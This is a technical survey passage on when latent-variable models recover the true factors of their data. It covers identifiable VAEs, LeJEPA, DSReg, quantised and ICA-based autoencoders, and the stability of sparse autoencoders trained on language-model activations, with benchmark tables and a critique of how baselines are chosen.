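In 2022, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues proved in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* that the model can be identifiable even when u is not observed. Environments A and B show how. If their data are pooled without labels, z₂ is still Gaussian, but z₁ follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, whose shape retains some information about the environments.

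Their prior is a mixture of an unknown number of Gaussians. The decoder is piecewise affine, meaning that it is linear apart from a shift within each of many regions, as in neural networks with the common ReLU activation. Stronger assumptions give stronger guarantees:

| Assumptions | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| Mixture prior and a piecewise affine decoder that is one-to-one in a weak sense | The distribution of the latents, up to an invertible linear map and a shift |
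| The same prior and an invertible ReLU decoder | The decoder as well, up to the same map and shift |
| Further conditions on the mixture | Both, up to reordering, rescaling and a shift |

The two-environment calculation shows how a mixture can remove the remaining linear ambiguity. If the latents are independent within each component, and two components have variances (1, 1) and (4, 1), any linear map that preserves independence in both components can only reorder and rescale the latents.

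Khemakhem and colleagues had proved that a deep latent-variable model is not identifiable under any prior that isn't conditioned on an observed variable u. Their proof is compatible with the identifiability result for piecewise affine decoders, because it allows the decoder to undo any transformation of the latents, and a piecewise affine decoder cannot exactly undo a curved one.

A single Gaussian is a mixture with one component, so the theorem of Kivva and colleagues also covers a plain VAE with a suitable ReLU decoder. In theory, the VAE's latents are fixed up to a linear map, which must be a rotation because the prior is a standard Gaussian. In practice, a ReLU network can approximate a curved transformation as closely as its size allows, so two models whose latents differ by much more than a rotation may fit a finite data set almost equally well.

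### LeJEPA: recovery up to a rotation

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives an example of a nonlinear transformation that cannot be detected from the distribution of the data. It rotates each point of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian about the centre by an angle proportional to the point's distance from the centre, which bends straight lines into spirals. Because the Gaussian density depends only on that distance, the observations still follow a standard Gaussian. A VAE could model them perfectly with a decoder that copies its latents to the output, but those latents would be spiral mixtures of the original coordinates.

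LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) with no decoder. A JEPA learns by comparing representations of related views, such as neighbouring video frames, instead of rebuilding the input. LeJEPA's training pulls the representations of related views together and keeps the overall distribution of representations close to a standard Gaussian. Without the Gaussian requirement, the network could give every input the same representation.

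The proof assumes independent Gaussian latents that change between views as

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The crucial step splits the variance of each learned latent into a part that is linear in the true latents, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Across the two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear latent has a correlation of 0.90 between views, while one with 20% quadratic variance has 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.88. Any curvature makes the views agree less, so the best representation is linear, and the Gaussian requirement turns the linear map into a rotation. This rules out the spiral.

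Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that only Gaussian latents give this linear guarantee in the class of worlds they consider, which have independent latents and additive noise. Linear ICA, by contrast, fails when the sources are Gaussian.

In simulations, a linear regression on LeJEPA's representation predicted the true latents with an R² above 0.999 for every size tested, from 2 to 1,024 latents. The encoder had the same design as the network that mixed the latents, which removes one source of failure. A linear regression on the raw observations already gave an R² between 0.73 and 0.78.

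A less artificial test used images of a simulated two-jointed robot arm. When the joint angles followed the assumed Gaussian process, R² reached 0.95. When a control policy moved the arm towards goals instead, the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the representation. With frames eight steps apart, the representation still predicted the two angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78. It had kept much of the information about the joints but mixed it with components that were not linear in the angles. The policy's data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which violation mattered most.

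### DSReg: choosing the rotation by its footprint

LeJEPA leaves the rotation of the latents unresolved, and no test on Gaussian latents alone can detect it. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how the latents affect the observations. It defines a latent's footprint as the set of observed variables (pixels, for images) that the latent can change.

Suppose hair length affects 300 pixels and skin brightness affects 500 others, for a total of 800 effects. After a rotation that mixes these two latents, each new latent affects all 800 pixels, for a total of 1,600 effects. Choosing the rotation with the fewest effects recovers the original latents. This also works when all the pixels affected by one latent are also affected by another. If lighting affects all 4,096 pixels of an image and hair length affects 300 of them, mixing the two raises the count from 4,396 to 8,192.

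Zheng and colleagues prove that this criterion recovers every latent up to order and sign if two conditions hold. The first, which they call Structural Diversity, is that no two latents have the same footprint. The second is that the effects of several latents on one pixel do not cancel when combined with fixed weights. A purely linear decoder violates the second condition, but recovery in their simulations was good once roughly a tenth of each observed variable came from a nonlinear function.

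The practical method starts from a trained LeJEPA representation. It estimates how the pixels change with the latents around several sample images, then searches for the rotation of the latents that minimises the sum of the absolute effects. This sum is easier to optimise than a count of the nonzero effects, but it depends on their sizes, so the rotation that minimises the sum may not minimise the count.

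| Data | R² before and after the rotation | MCC before | MCC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight factors, each in its own part of the image | 0.92 | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Eight objects, each moving in its own lane | 0.92 | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| A version of 3D Shapes with Gaussian factors | Unchanged | 0.640 | 0.921 |

MCC, the average correlation after one-to-one matching, rises sharply even though the information in the latents stays the same. PCA and ICA left the same latents nearly as mixed as before, as expected with Gaussian latents. When Zheng and colleagues gave pairs of latents identical footprints, the method found the two-dimensional space of each pair but not the individual latents.

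They suggest that identical footprints might not occur in the real world. But dSprites comes close to producing them, because a shape can appear almost anywhere, so horizontal and vertical movements change nearly the same set of pixels. The practical method may still work to some extent, since in any single image, moving a square horizontally changes its left and right edges, while moving it vertically changes its top and bottom edges. Zheng and colleagues report that DSReg beat β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs on a version of dSprites restricted to a quarter of the orientations, even though the LeJEPA representation only partly met the theory's requirements.

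### What the VAE controls for

An iVAE becomes a plain VAE if its prior and encoder both ignore u. A researcher can therefore train both models with the same network, number of latents, optimiser and training time, so that they differ only in the use of u. The difference in their MCC, averaged over enough seeds to smooth out the large variation between runs, estimates how much the added assumption improves recovery on that data set.

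The VAE's score also shows how high an MCC a model can reach without an identifiability proof. The rotated face model mixes all three factors in every latent, but its best matching has correlations of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, which average 0.67. An iVAE that scored 0.70 on the same data would barely improve on this, although 0.70 may look respectable on its own.

DSReg allows a tighter comparison because Zheng and colleagues score the same trained representation before and after the rotation, so differences between training runs cannot explain the gain. Li and colleagues use a mixture of controls. Their method, which builds on the β-VAE, handles noise that depends on the latents. In a chest X-ray, for instance, the latent might be the state of a lung cancer, and the noise might be how deeply the patient has breathed in. The depth of the breath may depend on the disease, and it affects many parts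 of the image.

On synthetic data, Li and colleagues report a higher MCC for their model than for the β-VAE, the iVAE and SlowVAE. Removing either the link between noise and latents or the penalty that favours sparse effects lowered their model's score. These two tests show more about the individual assumptions than the comparison with the β-VAE does, because each changes only one part of the model. The low scores of the iVAE and SlowVAE are also hard to interpret, because the theorem under test requires neither side information nor a time order, and without them those two models have no identifiability guarantee.

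### Comparisons that favour the new method

The plain VAE is a biased control because it favours latents with orthogonal effects. This bias puts it at a disadvantage in simulations with random mixing but helps it on dSprites and 3D Shapes, where the gap between it and models with identifiability proofs may be much smaller. The measured benefit of an identifiability assumption therefore depends on the data set as well as the method.

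Simulated data is often designed to satisfy the assumptions of the new method's theorem. In the DSReg benchmarks, each object has its own lane or each factor has its own part of the image, which guarantees distinct footprints. Li and colleagues built one synthetic data set for each of their two main theorems. Such tests can check whether a practical algorithm achieves the proven result despite imperfect training, but they cannot show that the assumptions hold for other data.

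The VAE may also have less information than the model it is compared with. LeJEPA trains on pairs of consecutive views, which the standard β-VAE objective does not use. The iVAE receives u, which may reveal a good deal about the factors by itself. Suppose u identifies the environment, and each latent has a variance of 1 within an environment, while its mean has a variance of 3 across environments. A model that ignored the image and returned the correct mean for each environment would explain three quarters of the variance in every latent, a correlation of 0.87.

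An invented set of results shows how further controls would change the conclusion:

| Model | MCC |
|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.70 |
| iVAE trained with u shuffled between images | 0.70 |
| Prediction from u alone | 0.87 |
| iVAE | 0.95 |

The iVAE beats the VAE by 0.25 but beats the prediction from u by only 0.08. The shuffled version confirms that the extra networks alone contribute nothing. Computing the correlations within each environment would also help, because u is constant there and cannot predict differences between images.

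Another remedy is to give the VAE the same information more simply. Mita and colleagues describe a β-VAE with an added penalty that ties its latents directly to the known factors, an approach Locatello and colleagues had tested with a few labels. If the iVAE cannot beat this model, its conditional prior adds little in practice. The iVAE may still be the better choice when u is only loosely related to the factors, because there are then no known factor values to tie the latents to.

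A badly chosen β also lowers the VAE's MCC for reasons unrelated to identifiability, so a fair study has to search over β, as Zheng and colleagues did for their dSprites comparison. The study should choose both methods' settings by the same rule. Choosing β by the VAE's MCC uses the true factors, so the comparison favours the VAE if the new method's settings are fixed in advance.

### What becomes of the guarantee when an assumption fails

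Some theorems come with a bound on the error. For LeJEPA, let δ be the amount by which training misses the best possible agreement between views, and ε the distance between the representation's covariance matrix and the identity matrix. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation of the true latents lies within an average squared distance of

D + (ε + D)²

of the learned ones. If ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, then D = 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. With the same δ and ρ = 0.99, D is 0.91 and the bound is 1.74, so very similar views require much more precise training. But this bound covers imperfect training only. It still assumes Gaussian latents, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone cannot show whether the real latents are Gaussian.

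Li and colleagues bound the effect of a false assumption about the world. Earlier proofs for noise that depends on the latents require different parts of an observation to be independent once the latents are known, which fails in the X-ray example. If the failure is small enough, their theorem still recovers the latents as a group exactly. If it is larger, the error is at most

(κP + κ̂P̂)/c,

where P limits the size of the failure, κ measures how strongly it can distort the result, and c measures how clearly different latent values differ in their effect on the data. The symbols with hats refer to the learned model. Doubling both P and P̂ doubles the bound. However, κ and c depend on the true latents, so a user cannot calculate the bound from the data, and it does not cover the recovery of individual latents.

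In other cases, part of the guarantee no longer holds at all. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, describe one in biology, where researchers switch genes on or off and measure the activity of all the genes in each cell. The identifiability theorems used for such data mostly require the interventions to change every latent. But in one widely used data set, with about 284 different interventions and measurements of some 19,000 genes, most of the cell's activity stays the same throughout. Jiang and colleagues argue that models built on these theorems then mix the unchanged background into the latents that should represent the interventions.

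PerturbedVAE divides the latents into a block that responds to interventions and a block that does not, and trains the second block to match between treated and untreated cells. It aims to recover the sparse effects of the interventions rather than every latent. This narrower aim fits iVAE theory, because the auxiliary variable u provides no information about the axes of latents that have the same standard Gaussian distribution for every value of u.

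## 2020 to 2026: harder data, and comparison with plain autoencoders

Most standard benchmarks are computer-generated and show every combination of factor values equally often. Both conditions make the task easier for a VAE. From 2020 on, several groups tested VAEs on data that relaxed these conditions. Others kept the standard data and found that autoencoders with no prior and no KL term separated the factors as well as VAEs did, or better.

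### Correlated factors

Träuble and co-authors (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on data in which they had introduced correlations between factors. The latents reflected these correlations, so correlated factors tended to stay entangled.

A penalty on dependence between latents makes this problem worse. When factors are correlated, as age and greyness of hair are, the penalty favours independent mixtures of them, such as their sum and difference, over a separate latent for each.

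Even without an added penalty, a VAE can drop the information that distinguishes two correlated factors. Suppose age and greyness change different pixels equally strongly, each has a variance of 1, and a linear VAE assumes a decoder noise variance of 0.1. If the factors are uncorrelated, the data vary equally in every direction and the objective has no preferred axes. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 1.8 in the direction where both factors rise together and 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The VAE then uses these two directions as its axes.

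At β = 4, a latent stays active only if the variance in its direction exceeds 0.4, so the model keeps the sum of age and greyness but loses their difference. If a young person with grey hair is one standard deviation below average in age and one above in greyness, the sum is zero, and the decoder produces a face of average age with hair of average greyness.

Träuble and co-authors resolved the entanglement in two ways, by using weak supervision during training and by correcting a trained model with a few labels. Both methods add information that the correlated images lack.

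### Combinations missing from the training data

One argument for separating factors is that a model should then generalize to new combinations of familiar values. For example, a model with one latent for shape and another for position might handle a square on the right after training on hearts everywhere but squares only on the left.

Montero and co-authors (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* by training VAEs with different degrees of disentanglement on images that left out some combinations of factors. The models handled the easiest cases, but even those with highly disentangled latents failed on the harder ones. Schott and co-authors (2021) ran a broader test in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods, some unsupervised and some using labels, and measured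 how well each model inferred the factors of images outside the training range. All the methods struggled, regardless of supervision or architecture.

A separation score computed on a complete grid of images is therefore weak evidence of how well a model separates factors in images outside that grid. This matters when someone audits a model because of unusual inputs, since a latent that varies with hair length in ordinary photographs may respond to something else in rare ones.

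### Real robot images

MPI3D contains photographs of a robot arm, so it can test whether results on rendered images carry over to a real camera. Hsu and colleagues used InfoM to measure modularity, the degree to which each latent encodes only one factor. Their β-VAE scored 0.45 on MPI3D and between 0.59 and 0.71 on three rendered data sets. In a comparison by Baykal and colleagues, a β-VAE scored 0.39 on MPI3D, 0.49 on Isaac3D and 0.62 on Shapes3D.

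Baykal and colleagues conclude that no method they tried, including their own, reached an acceptable level of disentanglement on MPI3D. They suggest this is because factors in real environments are interdependent, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the factors in MPI3D are independent by design. How the factors affect the pixels may matter more. For example, both position factors move the same arm, and a change in the object's shape may alter only a small part of the picture.

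The two comparisons also differ on how much information the β-VAE keeps. On MPI3D, its explicitness, which measures how well a linear model predicts the factors from all the latents, was 0.71 in one and 0.35 in the other. They used different networks, settings and training, so a score from another paper may be a poor estimate of what a VAE would achieve in a new experiment.

### Latent quantisation

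Hsu and colleagues replaced the VAE's noise and prior with rounding. In their quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE), each latent has its own list of ten permitted values. The encoder outputs a number for each latent, the model rounds it to the nearest permitted value, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the rounded latents.

Rounding blocks gradient-based training, because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. QLAE uses a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if rounding left its input unchanged. Two further losses, each with a weight of only 0.01, pull the permitted values towards the encoder's outputs and vice versa. The method also needs unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that favours simple encoders and decoders.

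Restricting each latent to a short list of values can discourage mixing of factors. Suppose two factors, a and b, each take the values 1 to 10. Two latents that copy the factors need ten values each, but latents equal to a + b and a − b need 19 each. With only ten available, some different images would receive the same code and reconstruction would suffer.

Some mixtures still fit. For example, latent 1 could be a, and latent 2 the last digit of a + b. For any fixed a, this digit takes all ten values as b varies, so the latents are independent and together determine both factors, although latent 2 mixes them. But the decoder has to undo the jump from 9 back to 0, which requires a more complicated function, and strong weight decay should discourage such functions.

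The experiments fit this reasoning, since neither ingredient was enough alone. QLAE's modularity averaged 0.76 over four data sets, but only 0.63 without weight decay. Hsu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay of a plain autoencoder, which averaged 0.40. QLAE averaged 0.68 when all latents shared one list of values.

| Modularity (InfoM) | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
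| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

QLAE led on three data sets and tied with the β-VAE on Falcor3D. On DCI disentanglement, which measures much the same property, QLAE led on all four. The table includes only models that reconstructed the images almost perfectly, which excludes VAEs that gain separation by producing blurred images.

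Hsu's group tuned one setting per method, choosing among five values of β from 0.1 to 10 for the VAEs and four levels of weight decay for QLAE. The comparison therefore does not show how a β-VAE with equally strong weight decay would have performed. Hsu and colleagues write that they do not understand why their method works as well as it does, and acknowledge that discrete latents may suit benchmarks whose factors are also discrete. However, QLAE could represent factors with up to 40 values by spreading them over several latents.

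### A second test of quantisation

Baykal and colleagues trained QLAE and the β-VAE again with a different network, and found a much smaller advantage.

| Modularity | QLAE, Hsu | QLAE, Baykal | β-VAE, Hsu | β-VAE, Baykal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Isaac3D | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| MPI3D | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Weight decay may explain part of this. For QLAE, Baykal and colleagues list the number of permitted values and the weights of the two small losses, but do not mention strong weight decay. Their 0.71 on Shapes3D is close to the 0.69 that Hsu's group obtained without it. The results on the other two data sets are lower than the lack of strong weight decay would account for, and the second comparison has no error bars.

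FactorQVAE quantises each latent to one of the same 64 values and adds FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation. The penalty raised modularity from 0.69 to 0.84 on Shapes3D and from 0.51 to 0.68 on Isaac3D, but only from 0.31 to 0.33 on MPI3D. Penalties developed for VAEs can therefore still help in a quantised model, at least on rendered images with independent factors.

### A decoder that preserves distances

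Nelson and colleagues use an even simpler method. They train a plain autoencoder with weight decay and then apply linear ICA to its latents. Their argument for why this should work has three steps:

1. Two perfectly trained networks produce the same output for each input. For squared error, this output is the average of everything the input leaves possible, so it is unique.
2. Suppose each decoder nearly preserves distances, so that two latent points are about as far apart as the images they produce. The distance between two images then fixes the distance between their latents in both networks. A map that preserves every distance can only rotate, reflect or shift, so the two sets of latents agree up to such a map.
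3. If the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA finds the rotation. Only the order and signs of the latents remain undetermined.

The argument tolerates some distortion. Let the decoder stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. After the best rotation, the latents of two runs then differ by at most

c √(2L + L²),

where c combines constants that do not depend on the model. With a distortion of 1%, this is 0.14c, and with 10% it is 0.46c. The bound therefore grows quickly at first, and a decoder has to preserve distances very closely for the theorem to promise much.

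The argument so far establishes only statistical identifiability, meaning that separate runs agree. To recover the true factors, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the data-generating process nearly preserves distances, that its factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that reconstruction is perfect.

These assumptions exclude the mixtures in the impossibility theorem. For two uniform latents, the theorem's function sent (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82) and (0.9, 0.8) to (0.62, 0.93). The original points are 0.30 apart and the new ones about 0.23, so a decoder that has to undo the function cannot preserve distances. For Gaussian latents the function is a rotation, which preserves distances, so that case needs a separate exclusion.

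ICA can also succeed where a VAE has no preferred axes, as with the two uniform factors of equal strength that Rolínek and colleagues tested. A plain autoencoder is probably a better starting point for ICA than a VAE, because the VAE's KL term pushes the distribution of the latents towards a Gaussian, and ICA relies on the latents being non-Gaussian.

### How well images meet the distance condition

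A white square on a black background illustrates the condition. Each small step to the right turns a strip of pixels white on the square's right side and black on its left, and the strips are the same size wherever the square starts. The position of a square of fixed size therefore meets the condition exactly, up to a constant scale.

If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one. Nelson and colleagues show that the distortion factor, 1 + L, is then at most the square root of the ratio of the largest size to the smallest. For a ratio of two, 1 + L is 1.41 and the bound equals c, about seven times its value at 1% distortion, so even this simple scene meets the condition only loosely.

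Nelson and colleagues tested the predicted effect on handwritten digits by training pairs of autoencoders whose design limited how far the decoder could distort distances. As the distortion decreased, the latents of the two networks matched more closely after the best rotation, even though reconstruction got worse. At the lowest setting the networks were entirely linear, so close agreement is unsurprising there, but the trend also held at intermediate settings. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to check directly in large networks.

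### Scores of the autoencoder with ICA

The benchmark experiment followed the protocol of Hsu's group on the same four data sets, with twice as many latents as factors. Only the weight decay setting varied. The table gives averages over the data sets.

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
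| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The increase from 0.39 to 0.65 is the strongest result, because ICA only chooses new axes and adds no information. Much of the autoencoder's poor score therefore came from the orientation of its latents, as with the AVAE that Saha and colleagues examined.

The lead over the VAEs is less secure. Nelson and colleagues took the VAE scores from the earlier paper instead of training the models again. Their reproduction of the plain autoencoder came close to the earlier result (0.39 against 0.40), which suggests that the two sets of experiments are comparable on average. But nearly all the lead comes from Shapes3D, where the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.79 and the β-VAE 0.59. On the other three data sets, the autoencoder with ICA averaged 0.60 and the β-VAE 0.59, and on MPI3D both VAEs scored higher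 than the autoencoder with ICA.

Each result also comes from only three training runs. The standard errors for modularity were 0.12 on MPI3D and 0.17 on Isaac3D, far larger than the differences from the β-VAE on those datasets.

Both papers used labels to select models, so all these scores are best-case results. Nelson and colleagues chose the training step with the highest average modularity and appear to have scored the same three runs. Hsu's group chose settings on two runs and then trained five new ones, so their scores are less likely to reflect luck. Someone without labels would have to choose the weight decay in some other way.

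The explicitness column in the main results should also be read with caution, because its figures for MPI3D (0.40 before ICA and 0.66 after) can't describe the same trained networks. ICA applies an invertible linear map, which can't change how well a linear model predicts the factors. In the paper's appendix, explicitness is accordingly the same before and after ICA on every data set.

Nelson and colleagues call their result state of the art, but QLAE, which appears only in their appendix, has a clearly higher average. The lower compactness (0.40, against 0.55 and 0.59 for the VAEs) matters less to an auditor, who can still interpret each latent when several follow the same factor.

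### Aligning separately trained networks

The same theory predicts that ICA will make separately trained networks agree more closely. Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of networks trained on the same data, including the two copies of the language model Pythia-160M. They also used masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image, and ResNet-18, an image classifier.

They ran ICA on each network separately, matched the resulting latents one to one, and measured the remaining distance as a share of the latent space's diameter. For comparison, they computed the best rotation using both networks at once.

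| Pair | Reordering only | ICA, then reordering | Best rotation | Share of the gap closed by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

ICA improved agreement for every pair without using the other network, so the latents must contain some non-Gaussian structure that both training runs reproduced. But for Pythia, three quarters of the gap remained. The measurements also used the networks' training data, so agreement on new data could be lower.

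### Cell microscopy

The last experiment in the study concerns batch effects, a real problem in biology. Researchers switch off a gene, photograph the cells and look for an effect. But images also differ between laboratories, microscopes and experiments, and these differences can hide a biological change or be mistaken for one.

Nelson and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on the latents of OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for cell images, to tell altered cells from untreated ones. They tested the trees on plates of cells not used for training. Boosted decision trees split the data on one latent at a time, so they depend on the choice of axes.

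They compared four versions of the latents. Whitening rescales the latents along their principal directions so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two of the versions add a rotation after whitening. AUROC, the accuracy measure, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random altered image above a random untreated one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table averages the published results over the six genes tested.

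| Latents | AUROC | Advantage of the best quarter of latents over the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 | 16% |
| Whitened | 0.717 | 33% |
| Whitened, then ICA | 0.733 | 39% |
| Whitened, then a random rotation | 0.703 | 29% |

The random rotation is a good control because, like ICA, it keeps all the information and changes only the axes. It lowers accuracy while ICA raises it, so the axes ICA finds are better than arbitrary ones for this task. The benefit is modest, however, and whitening alone accounts for more than half of the total gain over the original latents.

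The last column shows that information about the altered genes became concentrated in fewer latents. This is only indirect evidence that ICA separated biology from batch effects, because the experiment did not measure how much batch information those latents still carried. Measuring this would require labels for the sources of technical variation, many of which nobody records.

### Architecture and penalty strength in tables of measurements

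In questionnaires and many scientific data sets, researchers know in advance which measurements belong together. For example, six questions might measure anxiety and another six motivation. *Structural Equation–VAE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds this knowledge into a model called SE-VAE.

Each group of columns has its own latents and its own decoder. A separate nuisance latent, inferred from the whole table row, captures influences on all groups, such as a habit of agreeing with every question. Each decoder receives only its own group's latents and the nuisance latent, so the anxiety latents cannot help to reconstruct the answers about motivation.

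Zhang and colleagues tested SE-VAE on simulated tables with 4 to 12 independent factors, six columns per factor and between 2,000 and 50,000 rows. The columns depended nonlinearly on their factors, and a shared confounder affected all of them. SE-VAE scored higher than the plain VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE, DIP-VAE, β-TCVAE and a sixth VAE variant at every sample size. Its DCI disentanglement passed 0.75 with 30,000 to 50,000 rows.

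They then switched the penalties in SE-VAE's objective on and off. The KL penalty changed no score by more than 0.005. The total correlation penalty mattered more when data were scarce:

| Rows | Change in SAP | Change in DCI disentanglement | Change in average matched correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +0.24 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| 50,000 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.04 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the performance comes from the architecture rather than penalty strength. The results support this for large samples, but the ablation never removed the architecture. The evidence for its importance comes from the comparison with other VAEs, which were not given the column grouping. That grouping gives SE-VAE much of the answer, since the simulation built each group around one factor. A more informative control would give the same grouping to a simple method, such as a separate PCA for each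 group of columns.

### Which baselines to add to the β-VAE

A new method with a modularity of 0.64 on the four image data sets would beat both VAEs by a clear margin but do no better than a plain autoencoder with ICA, which takes about six hours of training per setting on one graphics processor. If the β-VAE were the only baseline, readers might attribute the gain to the new method's assumptions or extra information, when a better choice of axes could also produce it.

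Applying ICA to the new method's own latents would test this more directly. If the score rises, the method found the right latent space but not the best axes within it. Randomly rotating the latents should lower the score if the method has found meaningful axes. If it doesn't, either the axes have no special meaning or the score cannot detect mixing.

The VAEs still belong in the comparison because they did better than the autoencoder with ICA on MPI3D, are more compact on average, and rely on a different property of the data. An autoencoder with ICA should fail when the factors are Gaussian, while a VAE can still succeed if the factors' effects are orthogonal and differ in strength. On data with correlated factors, neither is an adequate baseline alone, because ICA and the VAE's prior both assume independence. A model trained with a few labels or with pairs of images would be harder to beat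 on such data.

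## 2023 to 2026: auditing the latents of trained networks

Someone who trains a VAE or an iVAE can choose an objective that favours readable latents, but an auditor of a large language model rarely can, because its developers have already trained it to predict text, an objective that does not reward readable parts. The auditor therefore has to decompose the finished model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

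*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the idea of auditing a trained network's latents to studies such as Elman's in 1991, which applied PCA to the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Later researchers inspected single neurons and found some that tracked quotation marks or line length. But many neurons respond in several unrelated contexts. One explanation is superposition, in which a network may store more features than a layer has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. This works as long as few features are active at once.

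Sparse coding, a technique from the 1990s, can return more directions than a layer has dimensions, which PCA and ordinary ICA cannot do. From 2023 on, researchers applied it to language models in the form of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and by mid-2024 they had scaled SAEs to models with billions of parameters.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE encodes an activation x as a long list of feature values z and rebuilds it as x̂ = Dz + b. The matrix D is called the dictionary. Each of its columns has length 1 and gives the direction that one feature adds to the activation. In one common version, training minimises

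‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

Suppose a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and x has a component a along it. The best feature value is then a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.2, a component of 1 gives 0.9, and a component of 0.08 gives 0. The popular TopK version drops the λ term and keeps the k largest values for each input.

A VAE's KL term also switches latents off, but in the linear case each latent is active either for every input or for none. In an SAE, a latent can be active for some inputs and off for others.

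| | Typical VAE | Typical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Raw data, such as images | Activations of a trained network |
| Number of latents | About ten, far fewer than the inputs | Thousands, e.g. 4,096 for activations of 768 numbers |
| Latents in use per input | All the active ones | Few, e.g. 40 |
| Decoder | Nonlinear network | Weighted sum of directions |
| Penalty | Distance from a Gaussian prior | Number or total size of the nonzero values |
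| Source of preferred axes | The encoder's diagonal covariance | Sparsity |

An SAE's sparsity penalty directly favors some axes over others, because rotating a feature that is active alone spreads its value over two features and raises the penalty. SlowVAE's penalty on changes favors some axes in a similar way.

The same preference can produce latents that mix features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, points out that if two features always occur together, no objective based on unlabelled reconstruction can reliably separate them. Sparsity makes this worse because the penalty is smaller for one merged feature than for two separate ones.

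A latent value of zero is also easy to misread. In a VAE, a latent near zero may be at its average value or unused. In an SAE, zero seems to mean that a concept is absent, but Paulo and Belrose (2025) cite a known exception in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. An SAE may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". When the text contains "lion", the "lion" feature can activate in place of the general one, which stays at zero. An auditor who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the word does not start with L.

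### Retraining an SAE with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs find the same features when only the random starting weights change. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, to maximise the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

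By this definition the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30%. The cut-off of 0.7 does not seem strict, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees, and many of the unshared features fell far below it. One feature clearly represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. That is lower than the similarity of about 0.15 that the closest of 32,768 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would typically reach.

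That example matters for audits because a feature can be easy to interpret and still be missing from the next run. Adding runs helps only slowly, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others. An auditor who searches a single SAE for a concept and finds nothing has learned little about whether the model represents it.

The instability depends on the SAE's design and training. SAEs with the λ penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the training objective, which has many local optima. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up activations rather than a definitive list of a model's features.

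### Conditions for finding the same features again

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, who had also worked on the study of plain autoencoders with ICA, ask in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) when an SAE should be statistically identifiable. Identifiability requires training runs to agree, up to order and sign, on both the dictionary and the feature values for each input.

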